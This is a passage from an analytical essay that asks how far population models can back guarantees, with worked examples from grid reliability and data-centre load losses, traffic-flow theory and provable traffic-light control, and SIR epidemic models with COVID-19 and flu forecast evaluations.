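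This kind of event was foreseeable, because a cold spell in February 2011 had also disabled power stations in Texas and led to rolling blackouts. Federal investigators had recommended better protection against cold, but the state left much of it to the stations' owners. After the 2021 disaster, NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees it, held a joint inquiry. The inquiry led to two new cold-weather standards, which FERC approved in February 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*.

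The Texas blackout counts as three days of shortage, the same as three separate evenings on which a utility disconnects a few streets for ten minutes. In 2024, the Texas utility regulator adopted a standard that still allows one shortage in ten years but also limits how long a shortage may last and how much demand may go unserved at once.

### Forecasting ten years ahead

Tomorrow's electricity demand depends on what millions of people do, but growth over ten years may depend on the investment plans of a few companies. In its latest long-term assessment, NERC projected that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centres. The previous year's projection was 132 GW. NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas it studies may have too little supply at some point in the period. It expects PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, to reach high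 risk in 2029.

These results depend on the plans that utilities submitted in July 2025. NERC uses a demand forecast with an even chance of being too low, and assumes average weather at the time of peak demand and plants that are available as often as in the past. The last assumption may be optimistic, since *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the energy unavailable in 2025 rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours for gas plants.

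The assessment may be too pessimistic in other respects. In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, a study by the consultancy Grid Strategies for four environmental groups, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that the demand forecast includes data centres that nobody has firmly committed to build. Developers may apply for several sites but intend to use only one, and utilities can earn more if high forecasts justify new investment. Utilities expect data centres to add about 90 GW by 2030, while an estimate based on chip supply implied about 65 GW.

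Brooks and colleagues also object that NERC counts planned data centres at an earlier stage than planned power stations. To count towards future supply, a power station needs a signed agreement to connect to the grid. When they include more of the likely power stations, more imports from neighbouring regions and fewer data centres, they calculate that every region could meet its peak summer demand in 2030.

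The point about double-counting is convincing, and NERC acknowledges that newer forecasts from Texas and PJM show some projects being delayed or not going ahead. The 65 GW figure is weaker evidence because it comes from an analysis published in May 2024, and investment in AI has grown a great deal since then. A comfortable summer also doesn't show that PJM has enough supply, because NERC finds the greatest risk there on winter mornings and evenings.

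Estimates of the risk therefore vary widely. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC saw no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026. But *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator whose worst case has more than 13 days of shortage a year, over 100 times PJM's criterion. LOLE can be calculated precisely once the inputs are fixed, but the main input here is a guess about how much a single industry will build.

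### Data centres that disconnect together

A grid can suddenly lose demand as well as supply, as has happened with data centres. On 10 July 2024 a surge protector failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers isolated the line within a twentieth of a second. Most such faults are temporary, so the equipment automatically tried to switch the line back on, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, and each time the local voltage briefly fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

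Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips, and many return to the grid within moments. But some also had a control that typically transferred the site to its backup supply after three dips within a minute, and the site stayed on it until someone reconnected it to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

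A similar event removed another 1,500 MW or so on 17 February 2025. The largest came at 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026, when a cable pulled free from its fitting on a line in the same area. Dominion, the local utility, gives the apparent cause as badly tightened bolts. About 2,970 MW of data-centre demand transferred to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and the high voltage led more data centres to disconnect, in a second wave of 1,099 MW. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, according to PJM, which had never experienced a larger one. (The two waves add up to slightly more, and Dominion's figures are preliminary.)

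The first wave came after about 20 seconds in which several attempts to reconnect the line failed. That timing would fit another counting rule, although the preliminary findings do not identify one. The second wave resembles Granovetter's riot because the first departures pushed other sites past their thresholds.

No one had arranged for the sites to act together. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, explains that the industry copied the same reference designs from campus to campus. Each setting made sense for its own building, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a computer failure can be very expensive. But the sites shared both the rule and the voltage that triggered it, so one fault produced the same response in all of them.

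Demand records from days without a fault would not have shown this dependence. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can together draw at most about 6,400 MW, so the 2026 event removed demand equal to nearly 60% of their combined maximum.

The grid held partly because it is very large. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of less than 4%. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that flows to neighbouring grids rose by about 3,200 MW within half a minute, so the neighbours absorbed much of the surplus at first. The supply frequency, which should be 60 hertz, rose only to 60.092. PJM reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, and the limit is 30. Meanwhile, automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down. The data centres returned within half an hour.

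The same loss might have been more dangerous when demand was low, because many power stations are then already running at their minimum and cannot reduce output further. An LOLE calculation would not include that danger. On 22 July PJM had too much electricity, so the day counts as a success under the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

### New rules for data centres

Regulators had begun to act before the largest event. In May 2026, NERC (2026) issued an alert with seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including collecting data on how data centres respond to disturbances. On 16 July, six days before the event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) required NERC to submit enforceable standards by 31 December and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

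NERC drafted three new standards, covering the data and studies needed before a site connects, communication with grid operators, and the coordination of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). The industry approved them in a final ballot in October, and they apply to sites of 50 MW or more with a connection of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards become enforceable only once FERC approves them.

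The first set does not include a ride-through requirement, a rule on how severe a dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add one in 2027. Texas has had one in force since 1 August 2026, and a draft NERC paper proposes using it as the starting point for the rest of the continent, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. PJM has drafted its own.

Better data improves a safety case by giving planners a more accurate model of what data centres will do, but a site remains free to disconnect. A ride-through requirement limits when a site may disconnect, and planners can rely on it if owners comply and regulators test the equipment. Until planners have reliable data, they can assume the worst. For doubtful cases, ERCOT advises modelling a site as disconnecting whenever the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and as staying off for the rest of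 the simulation.

### Reserves and emergency procedures

The one-day-in-ten-years standard guarantees an expected frequency of shortages under a model of weather, demand and breakdowns. It does not limit the number of shortages in any particular decade. Its reliability depends on how well the model accounts for events that affect many customers or power stations at once, and grid operators do not rely on it alone.

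Grid operators keep enough reserves for the next few minutes and hours to replace the biggest single source of supply, however unlikely it is to fail. This is closer to a worst-case proof than to a forecast, though it covers only the failures on the operators' list. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for one faulty line to cut demand by as much as several power stations produce.

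If reserves run out, operators can import electricity, pay large customers to use less, and finally disconnect some areas to protect the rest. Texas recently gave ERCOT the power to make large new customers cut their demand in an emergency. This partly explains why NERC's estimate of how much demand Texas can cut in summer 2026 has risen from 2.7 to 13.3 GW. Relays also disconnect customers automatically if the frequency falls too far, faster than any operator could.

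These emergency measures do not require anyone to have predicted the cause of the shortage. Early on 15 February 2021, the frequency in Texas stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations would have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Restarting it could have taken weeks. Although the forecast had failed, ERCOT's operators prevented a collapse by cutting power to millions of people, who suffered terribly in the freezing weather.

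## Can road traffic be modelled well enough to prove things about it?

Traffic engineers have one advantage over electricity planners, who have to infer almost everything about their customers from past demand. A car that enters a stretch of road must either leave it or still be there, and researchers have used this fact to prove that a set of traffic lights will keep queues below a limit. Their proofs also need much less certain assumptions about what drivers do.

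### Flow, density and speed

Engineers describe the traffic on a road by its flow q (the number of vehicles passing a point each hour), its density k (the number on each kilometre) and its average speed v. For steady traffic:

q = kv

If each kilometre of road holds 30 vehicles and all of them move at 70 km/h, 2,100 pass a given point each hour. When speeds vary, the same calculation requires the average speed of the vehicles on a stretch of road at one moment, according to *Macroscopic traffic models*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wu, 2026). Roadside detectors usually average the speeds of vehicles as they pass instead, which gives fast ones too much weight. The two averages typically differ by 1–5%, and by more in congestion.

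In the mid-1950s James Lighthill and Gerald Whitham, and independently Paul Richards, turned these quantities into a model of how traffic changes along a road. It has two parts. The first is conservation of vehicles:

∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0

The first part of the model is that the number of vehicles on a stretch without junctions changes only by the number that enter minus the number that leave. This holds whether drivers are reckless or careful. The second part is a curve that gives the speed of traffic at each density. The curve depends on driver behaviour, because it reflects how closely people are willing to follow one another.

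The American engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed the simplest curve in 1935, a straight line from the free speed on an empty road down to zero at the jam density, where traffic stands still. With a free speed of 80 km/h and a jam density of 110 vehicles per kilometre:

v = 80 × (1 − k/110)

| Density (vehicles per km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 | 60 | 1,650 |
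| 55 | 40 | 2,200 |
| 82.5 | 20 | 1,650 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

The road's capacity is 2,200 vehicles an hour, reached at 40 km/h. Any lower flow can occur in two ways, with a few fast vehicles or many slow ones.

Suppose that 1,650 vehicles an hour approach a stationary queue at 60 km/h. Conservation fixes the speed at which the boundary between the two moves:

(0 − 1,650) / (110 − 27.5) = −20 km/h

The tail of the queue therefore moves back towards approaching drivers at 20 km/h. If drivers stopped closer together, at 140 vehicles per kilometre, the same formula would give about 15 km/h. The formula is certain, but the numbers put into it, such as this spacing, depend on how drivers behave.

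### Traffic lights that provably limit queues

Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to compute a plan for traffic lights together with a proof that it works. They divide a street network into links, each with a queue. In each time step, a link with a green light sends forward the smallest of three quantities: the vehicles waiting, the most that can cross in one step, and the number for which there is room downstream. The queue then changes by simple bookkeeping:

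next queue = queue − vehicles leaving + vehicles from upstream + new arrivals

The requirements are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often". For a main road with four intersections, Coogan and colleagues required that each of its four links eventually hold no more than 30 vehicles and stay that way. Every cross street also had to get a green light infinitely often. At the last intersection, each green had to last at least two 15-second steps, as might be needed to let pedestrians cross.

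Queue lengths can combine in infinitely many ways, so the method groups the combinations into boxes, each covering a range of lengths for every link. The computer then has to find which boxes the network could reach next under each setting of the lights.

This step would normally become unmanageable as the network grows, but traffic has a property called *componentwise monotonicity*, which means that lengthening any one queue can only push the next queue on a given link in one direction. That next queue can only get longer if the current queue on the link itself, upstream or downstream is longer. A longer queue on an adjacent link, fed by the same intersection, can only make it shorter, because cars waiting to enter the full adjacent link block those behind them. The next queue is therefore longest when the adjacent queues are at the bottom of their ranges and the others are at the top, and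 shortest in the opposite case. For a given range of arrivals, two calculations per link cover every combination in the box.

The rest is like solving a board game. The controller chooses the lights, an imaginary opponent chooses the arrivals, and the computer searches for a strategy that meets the requirements whatever the opponent does. The example had ten links, 408 boxes and 16 settings of the lights, and the whole computation took about 47 minutes on a laptop. In a sample simulation, three of the main links filled up repeatedly under a fixed plan that alternated between the main road and the cross streets, while the computed plan kept them clear.

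The proof assumes that arrivals stay within a known set and that the fraction of drivers who turn each way at an intersection is constant. The first assumption is a nondeterministic model of the whole population, like the one suggested earlier for the city's electricity, so the proof holds under any correlation between drivers that keeps arrivals within the set. The second is more likely to fail. In the example, half of the vehicles leaving the first link continue along the main road, so at most 10 enter the next link in each step when the light is green. If a closed road elsewhere made nine in ten continue, up to 18 could enter, and the proof would no longer apply.

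The proof also has limits. "Eventually" sets no deadline, though the language can express one. When an entry link is full, the model leaves out new vehicles, whereas real drivers would queue in the streets outside. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of links, so the method doesn't extend easily to a whole city.

No plan can work if too many vehicles arrive, so any guarantee about queues needs a limit on arrivals. *A Benchmark Problem in Transportation Networks* (Coogan and Arcak, 2018) gives an example of a two-lane motorway that can carry 40 vehicles every 30 seconds. Of the 40 that reach an exit, 30 continue, and an entry ramp adds 10, so the next stretch is exactly full. If 11 arrive at the ramp every 30 seconds and a signal there lets only 10 through, the queue on the ramp grows by 120 vehicles an hour.

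### Other formal work on traffic

SAVe Lab's *Towards Formal Verification of Macroscopic Models in Traffic Flow Theory* formally defines density, flow, mean speed and shockwaves in HOL Light, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a few logical rules. The lab, at Pakistan's National University of Sciences and Technology, applied these definitions to a German motorway. Checking proofs this way rules out algebraic mistakes in, say, the formula for the tail of a queue, but it cannot show that German drivers follow a particular speed–density curve.

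*Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic* (Nour and Zaki, 2021) reviews other examples. One group used formal verification to check that a motorway system calculates the right speed limit and passes it on to vehicles. Another group divided a network into neighbourhoods, with contracts on how much traffic each may send to the next, so that proofs for each neighbourhood combine into a proof for the whole network. This reduces the problem of scale, but the proof still depends on drivers arriving and turning as the contracts assume.

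### Jams without a bottleneck

An experiment exposed a basic fault in the model of Lighthill, Whitham and Richards. In 2008 Japanese physicists reported that they had spaced 22 cars evenly on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to about 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, hills or narrow sections. Within minutes a cluster of stopped cars formed and travelled backwards around the circle.

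No speed–density curve can reproduce this result. If the density is the same everywhere on the circle, the conservation equation keeps it that way, and small disturbances do not grow in this model. Real drivers react late and brake a little too hard, so each one can amplify the slowdown ahead. The number of cars stayed at 22 throughout, so conservation held and the error was in using a speed–density curve to describe how drivers behave.

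Models of individual drivers do better. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) fitted such a model to this experiment, then applied it to a later experiment on a 314-metre track inside a baseball stadium. The model reproduced the average speed, the length of the jam and the density at which jams begin, about 86 cars per kilometre, or 27 cars on that track. So the group still behaves regularly, in that traffic becomes unstable at a predictable density, but this does not reveal which driver will start a jam.

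Traffic engineers disagree about how often jams form without a bottleneck on real roads, and some believe that every jam has a bottleneck that observers overlooked. However, *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* cites aerial photographs of a jam that forms on a multi-lane highway, moves backwards and dissolves for no visible reason. The circular track certainly exaggerates the effect. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the track's waves were about ten times as closely packed as those on real roads.

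Even in an ordinary jam, one density can correspond to more than one speed. *Microscopic features of moving traffic jams* followed a group of seven vehicles through a jam and found that drivers braking at the back of it accept shorter time gaps than those accelerating away at the front. On a graph of flow against density, the group traces a loop instead of retracing a single curve.

A road's capacity varies. The road may carry a given flow all morning on Monday and break down at the same flow on Tuesday. Once a queue has formed, the flow out of it is typically 5 to 15% lower than the flow the road carried before. Suppose 2,100 vehicles an hour arrive at a point with a capacity of 2,200. No queue forms until one driver brakes sharply. If capacity then falls by 10%, to 1,980, the queue grows by 120 vehicles an hour, although arrivals have not changed. A designer can allow for this by proving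 the result for a range of capacities, but will then be able to prove fewer requirements.

The effect of control also varies from day to day. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) examined 5.6 km of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, during the same morning hour on different days. It used a simulation fitted to each day's traffic to estimate the share of congestion that ideal speed limits could have removed. The estimates ranged from 17% to 89% over eight congested days, so a traffic authority that promised the average improvement would often have been wrong.

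### Cars that damp stop-and-go waves

If drivers create waves, a car that drives differently might remove them. American researchers repeated the circular-track experiment on a 260-metre circle with one automated car among 21 human drivers. The automated car held a steady speed and let the gap in front of it absorb the waves. Fuel use fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). In another run, a human drove the same car in a way that damped the waves. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that when the driver stopped doing this, the wave returned and fuel use rose to 21.6 litres per 100 km, almost the same as the 21.8 measured before the damping.

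The researchers then moved to a public road. For five days in November 2022, a consortium of universities sent 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24, in coordination with Nissan and the state's transport department (Vanderbilt University, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*). A central planner sent each car a target speed over the mobile network, and onboard software adjusted the cruise control (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The cars were expected to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

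Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used roadside cameras to track the vehicles around one of the cars as it met a wave. The variance of speeds in the 400 metres behind the car was 52% lower than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it, while in a lane without a controlled car the wave passed through undiminished. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and when measured over 1,400 metres in each direction, the variance was 5% higher behind it than ahead. This is good evidence that one car can smooth the traffic close behind it, but the analysis covers only one wave on one morning, so it cannot show how reliably a car will do so.

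Other cars in the test used controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues explain how they built these controllers in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). In their survey of earlier work, Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% reduction in carbon dioxide for the controllers' multi-car field test.

In their own study, Ji and colleagues estimated how much smoothing traffic waves on this road could reduce emissions. They reconstructed car journeys from nine weeks of camera data, then calculated a smoother version of each with the same start, finish and travel time. Carbon dioxide emissions from cars were 9.8–14.1% lower in the smoother versions, depending on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was about twice as large. These figures are for calculated journeys, not for real cars that drove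 more smoothly.

The calculation kept each car within a tenth of a mile (160 metres) of its original position because, in earlier field experiments, other drivers moved into larger gaps or tailgated the car that had opened them. A controller tuned on records of traffic without such cars would have had no data on either reaction.

### Evacuations and navigation apps

On a normal day people set out at different times for different places, so the number of cars entering the roads stays within a familiar range. An evacuation order or a frightening forecast can put everyone on the road at once. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans, about 2.5 million people, possibly more, left the Houston area. Many lived outside the zones that officials had asked to evacuate. Some drivers spent more than 20 hours on trips that normally take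 four or five, and roughly 100 people died in the evacuation, 23 of them in a bus fire.

Conservation of vehicles alone shows why the roads failed. If 500,000 cars leave a city on ten lanes that each carry 2,200 cars an hour, the last car leaves after nearly 23 hours, even if capacity never drops. A traffic model can predict that delay accurately if someone has already predicted how many people will leave.

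Navigation apps create a different correlation, because they can send many drivers to the same detour. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour pass an exit, and each takes it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. About 100 leave, give or take 10. Now suppose 30% follow an app that recommends the exit because of a jam ahead. If the others behave as before, about 370 leave. The turning fraction that Coogan and colleagues assume to be constant has nearly quadrupled when the network is already congested. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were directing drivers through it towards the George Washington Bridge.

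*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that drivers who each take the route that is best for them do not minimise congestion, because they don't take into account the delay they cause to others. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) sets out conditions under which drivers who learn of additional routes can end up in worse congestion themselves.

In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow road that takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. An app then reveals a short link that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. Every driver now does best to use both narrow roads, so all 4,000 use each one and the journey takes 40 + 40 =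 80 minutes. Anyone who went back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

Models of navigation apps suggest both benefits and harms. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulated a motorway with alternative streets beside it. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the slow motorway while the streets were fast. As more people used an app, the travel times converged, which made the outcome more predictable but not necessarily efficient. In the model of *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020), apps can help a network carry its maximum flow but may make that state less stable. For example, if everyone reacts to slightly old information, drivers can crowd onto the faster route until it becomes the slower one, then switch back. Behaviour can be even more closely correlated among cars that share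 driving software, like the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

### Queue limits and collisions

An aggregate model can support a guarantee that a queue will not reach back to a junction, or that a road will carry a minimum flow, because both are statements about numbers of vehicles. The guarantee depends on limits on arrivals, turning fractions and capacity, and roadside detectors can check all three throughout the day. It is most believable when something enforces the limits, such as a signal that restricts entry to a motorway.

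The same model cannot rule out a particular collision. At 27.5 vehicles per kilometre, the average distance from one front bumper to the next is 36 metres. The cars might be evenly spaced, or one might be two metres from the car in front and about to hit it. The density is the same in both cases, so a proof based only on density cannot show which one is happening.

Proofs about collisions have to follow individual vehicles. Hayat and colleagues' car includes a safety module that calculates the highest speed at which it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible:

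v_safe = √(2a(h − s + u²/2b))

Here h is the gap to the car ahead, s a minimum distance, u that car's speed, and a and b the maximum braking of the rear and front cars. Suppose both can brake at 6 metres per second squared and s is 2 metres. With a gap of 30 metres behind a car moving at 25 metres per second, the rear car's safe speed is 31, so a rear car travelling at 25 is well below it. The safe speed holds however the driver in front behaves, so calculating it requires no statistics about drivers.

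But the proof assumes that nobody makes an unsafe lane change. If another car cuts in eight metres ahead at 20 metres per second, the safe speed immediately drops to about 22, so a car travelling at 25 is too fast. Nour and Zaki propose checking every vehicle's speed and braking against formal rules. They tested this on simulated traffic. Such a monitor can identify dangerous driving only after it has begun.

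A regulator could instead set a limit on the total number of deaths. If fatal crashes were independent, the total in a country with 36,000 road deaths a year would vary by chance by only about 200 from year to year. The United States had about 36,000 road deaths in 2019 and about 39,000 in 2020, although the pandemic had cut the distance people drove by roughly a tenth.

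## What happens to epidemic models when people react to the epidemic?

Epidemic models are built much like the traffic model. One part is bookkeeping, since everyone is susceptible, infectious or recovered, and anyone who leaves one group joins another. The other part is how often people meet, which depends on their behaviour. That behaviour also depends on the course of the epidemic, which the model is meant to predict. Many people stay at home when they hear that a disease is killing their neighbours.

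### The susceptible–infected–recovered model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick introduced the basic model in 1927. Of N people, S are susceptible, I are infectious, and R have recovered and are immune. People meet at random. One infectious person would infect β others a day if everyone else were susceptible, and infectious people recover at a rate of γ a day. Because only a share S/N of the people they meet can catch the disease, new infections occur at the rate βSI/N. With s, i and r for the three shares of the population:

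ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. Suppose R₀ is 2.5 and people stay infectious for six days on average. When only a fraction s of the population is susceptible, each case infects an average of 2.5 × s others. This falls below one when s drops below 40%, so the number of infectious people starts to fall once 60% of the population is no longer susceptible. But about 23% of the population is infectious at that point, and they go on infecting others.

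The final share infected, z, follows from one person's chance of escape. By the end, the people who caught the disease have exposed everyone else to an average of R₀z infectious contacts each, and the chance of having had none is exp(−R₀z). In a large population, that chance equals the share who escape:

1 − z = exp(−R₀z)

For R₀ = 2.5 the solution is z = 0.89. So about 89% of people eventually catch the disease if nobody changes their behaviour.

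### Kurtz's theorem

The equations describe shares of the population that change smoothly, but real infections happen one at a time and by chance. *Elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field model for the SIR process* (2015) credits the mathematician Thomas Kurtz with first proving, in 1970, that the equations and the random process agree in large populations. As the population size N grows, the probability that the random epidemic differs from the equations by more than a given margin at any time in a fixed period goes to zero. This holds for any margin, such as 1% of the population, and any fixed period, such as 100 days.

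The theorem has several conditions, which *Influence Spread in Social Networks* (2014) lists for a similar model of how ideas spread:

- The rates depend only on the shares of people in each group.
- A small change in the shares causes at most a proportionally small change in the rates.
- Each event moves only a few people, so it changes the shares by about 1/N.
- The starting shares settle to fixed values as N grows.
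- The period is fixed in advance.

The second condition excludes the simplest kind of threshold behaviour. If everyone stayed at home the moment deaths passed 100 a day, the infection rate would drop instantly, and the basic theorem would not apply.

*Statistical inference for unknown parameters of stochastic SIS epidemics on complete graphs* (2020) uses a companion result that gives the size of the random variation. The number of people in each group typically differs from the prediction by a multiple of √N, as with coin tosses. People who infect one another are not independent, but when a fixed share of the population is infectious at the start, the correlation between any two people falls in proportion to 1/N, so the variance floor disappears as N grows.

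Even in a large population, the outcome of an epidemic is uncertain if people share a factor that the model treats as known but that is actually uncertain. If R₀ could be anywhere from 2 to 3, the final share infected could be anywhere from 80% to 94%, and a larger population does not narrow that range.

### Where the limit misleads

In the equations, any outbreak with R₀ above 1 grows, but in the random model a single case has a 40% chance of starting a chain of infection that dies out by itself. Five separate cases all fail to start an epidemic only about 1% of the time. When the outbreak does grow, early luck affects its timing. If infections double every three days, an outbreak that starts six days late has a quarter as many infections on any date during the growth phase as one that starts on time.

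Superspreading makes the early stage much less predictable. Suppose that nine in ten cases infect nobody and the tenth infects 25 people on average. R₀ is still 2.5, but an outbreak started by a single case now dies out about 91% of the time, and outbreaks started by five separate cases all die out about 63% of the time. A town could escape several introductions of the virus, and its residents could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

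People also meet the same family and colleagues repeatedly instead of mixing at random. *A stochastic SIR network epidemic model with preventive dropping of edges* (2018) proves that a law of large numbers still holds when a disease spreads over a network of lasting contacts, even if people break off contacts to avoid infection. The model needs more equations than one with random mixing, and applying it requires knowing the network and the rate at which people withdraw.

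The equations can predict that a disease persists forever at a steady level, but in a finite population chance eventually eliminates it. Before vaccination, measles repeatedly died out in towns of fewer than roughly 250,000 people until a traveller brought it back. *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) extends the approximation to much longer periods for models of this type, including one in which immunity wears off.

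### Fluid model checking

Model checking automatically tests whether a model satisfies a precisely stated requirement. For random models of populations, the usual obstacle is the number of possible states. A thousand people can be divided among three groups in 501,501 ways, and a million people in about 500 billion ways.

Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, avoid this by checking one person against the average behaviour of everyone else. In a large population, whether that person gets infected is still random, but the infection rate around them is almost exactly the one given by the equations. The computer solves the equations once and then follows a single person whose risk changes over time. Suppose the equations give an average of 1% of people infectious over the next 30 days. With β = 0.42, a susceptible person's chance of infection in that period is 1 − exp(−0.42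 × 0.01 × 30), or about 12%, which meets a requirement that the chance stay below 15%.

The computation required doesn't grow with the population. *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2015) describes the original method as the first way to verify extremely large systems without repeated simulation, though it covered only requirements with a time limit. The paper extends the method to accumulated quantities, such as a person's expected number of days in hospital.

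A hospital needs a guarantee about the total number of patients, not about any one patient. *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (2017) checks some requirements of this kind by adding random variation of order √N around the solution of the equations. For a city of a million, this variation is so small that nearly any number of beds is either almost certain to be enough or almost certain not to be. That confidence doesn't match hospitals' experience in winter, and it comes from treating the transmission rate β as known.

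Bortolussi and Hillston show that their answers become correct as the population grows, but this result alone does not establish how large the population must be. Convergence of this kind ranks below a sound bound on the scale for verifiers in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal.

### Plateaus and repeated waves

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let contacts fall as deaths rise. If δ is the number of deaths a day, the model multiplies the normal rate of transmission by:

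1 / (1 + (δ/δ_c)^k)

Here δ_c is the daily death toll at which people's caution halves transmission, and k controls how sharply they react. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections stop growing when R₀ times this factor equals one. Solving for δ gives a plateau:

δ = δ_c (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

In a population of 10 million with R₀ = 2.5, δ_c = 50 and k = 1, deaths level off at about 75 a day. If they rise above that level, people withdraw and infections fall, and if they drop below it, people go out more and infections rise again. In the basic model, with a six-day infectious period and 1% of infections fatal, deaths would have peaked at about 3,900 a day. The plateau corresponds to about 7,500 infections a day, and at that rate it would take more than two years for 60% of people to catch the disease.

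Epidemic waves appear when people react to delayed information. Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before death to their model, and longer stays produced larger oscillations. If infections double every four days and deaths follow two weeks later, infections are 11 times higher by the time those deaths occur. People therefore cut their contacts too late and relax too late. Navigation apps with old information can cause similar swings in traffic.

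Weitz and colleagues compared the model with deaths and phone-based mobility data from 17 US states in 2020. The death curves did have plateaus and long shoulders. But in most states people started moving around more before deaths peaked, when the model required them to be at their most cautious. The researchers reproduced this by adding fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks to the model. They present that version as a proof of concept. Because they devised it after seeing the data, it is weak evidence that they had found the right rule.

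Kurtz's theorem still applies when people react to the epidemic, because the infection rate still changes smoothly with the state of the epidemic. But the theorem applies to any smooth reaction, so it doesn't help modellers choose one. The choice matters because the plateau would be twice as high if people halved transmission at 100 deaths a day instead of 50.

### How the forecasts performed

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from dozens of teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a combined forecast, or ensemble. Each team gave a best guess and prediction intervals. A reliable 95% interval contains the eventual figure 95% of the time.

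Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, assessed 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases. The forecasts in both studies were for one to four weeks ahead. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, examined the CDC's similar programme, which forecasts flu admissions up to three weeks ahead.

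| Forecast | Share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths by state, ensemble, whole period | 90% |
| COVID-19 deaths, ensemble, some state waves | under 80% |
| COVID-19 cases, growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves | under 50% |
| Flu admissions, national ensemble, 2022–23 | 81% |
| Flu admissions, national ensemble, 2023–24 | 91% |
| Flu admissions, national ensemble, 2024–25 | 92% |

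On average, the ensemble's error score for deaths was 39% lower than that of a baseline that assumed next week would resemble this week. But forecasters tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The error was about 76% higher for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. Individual models' 95% intervals contained between 31% and 93% of outcomes, depending on the model.

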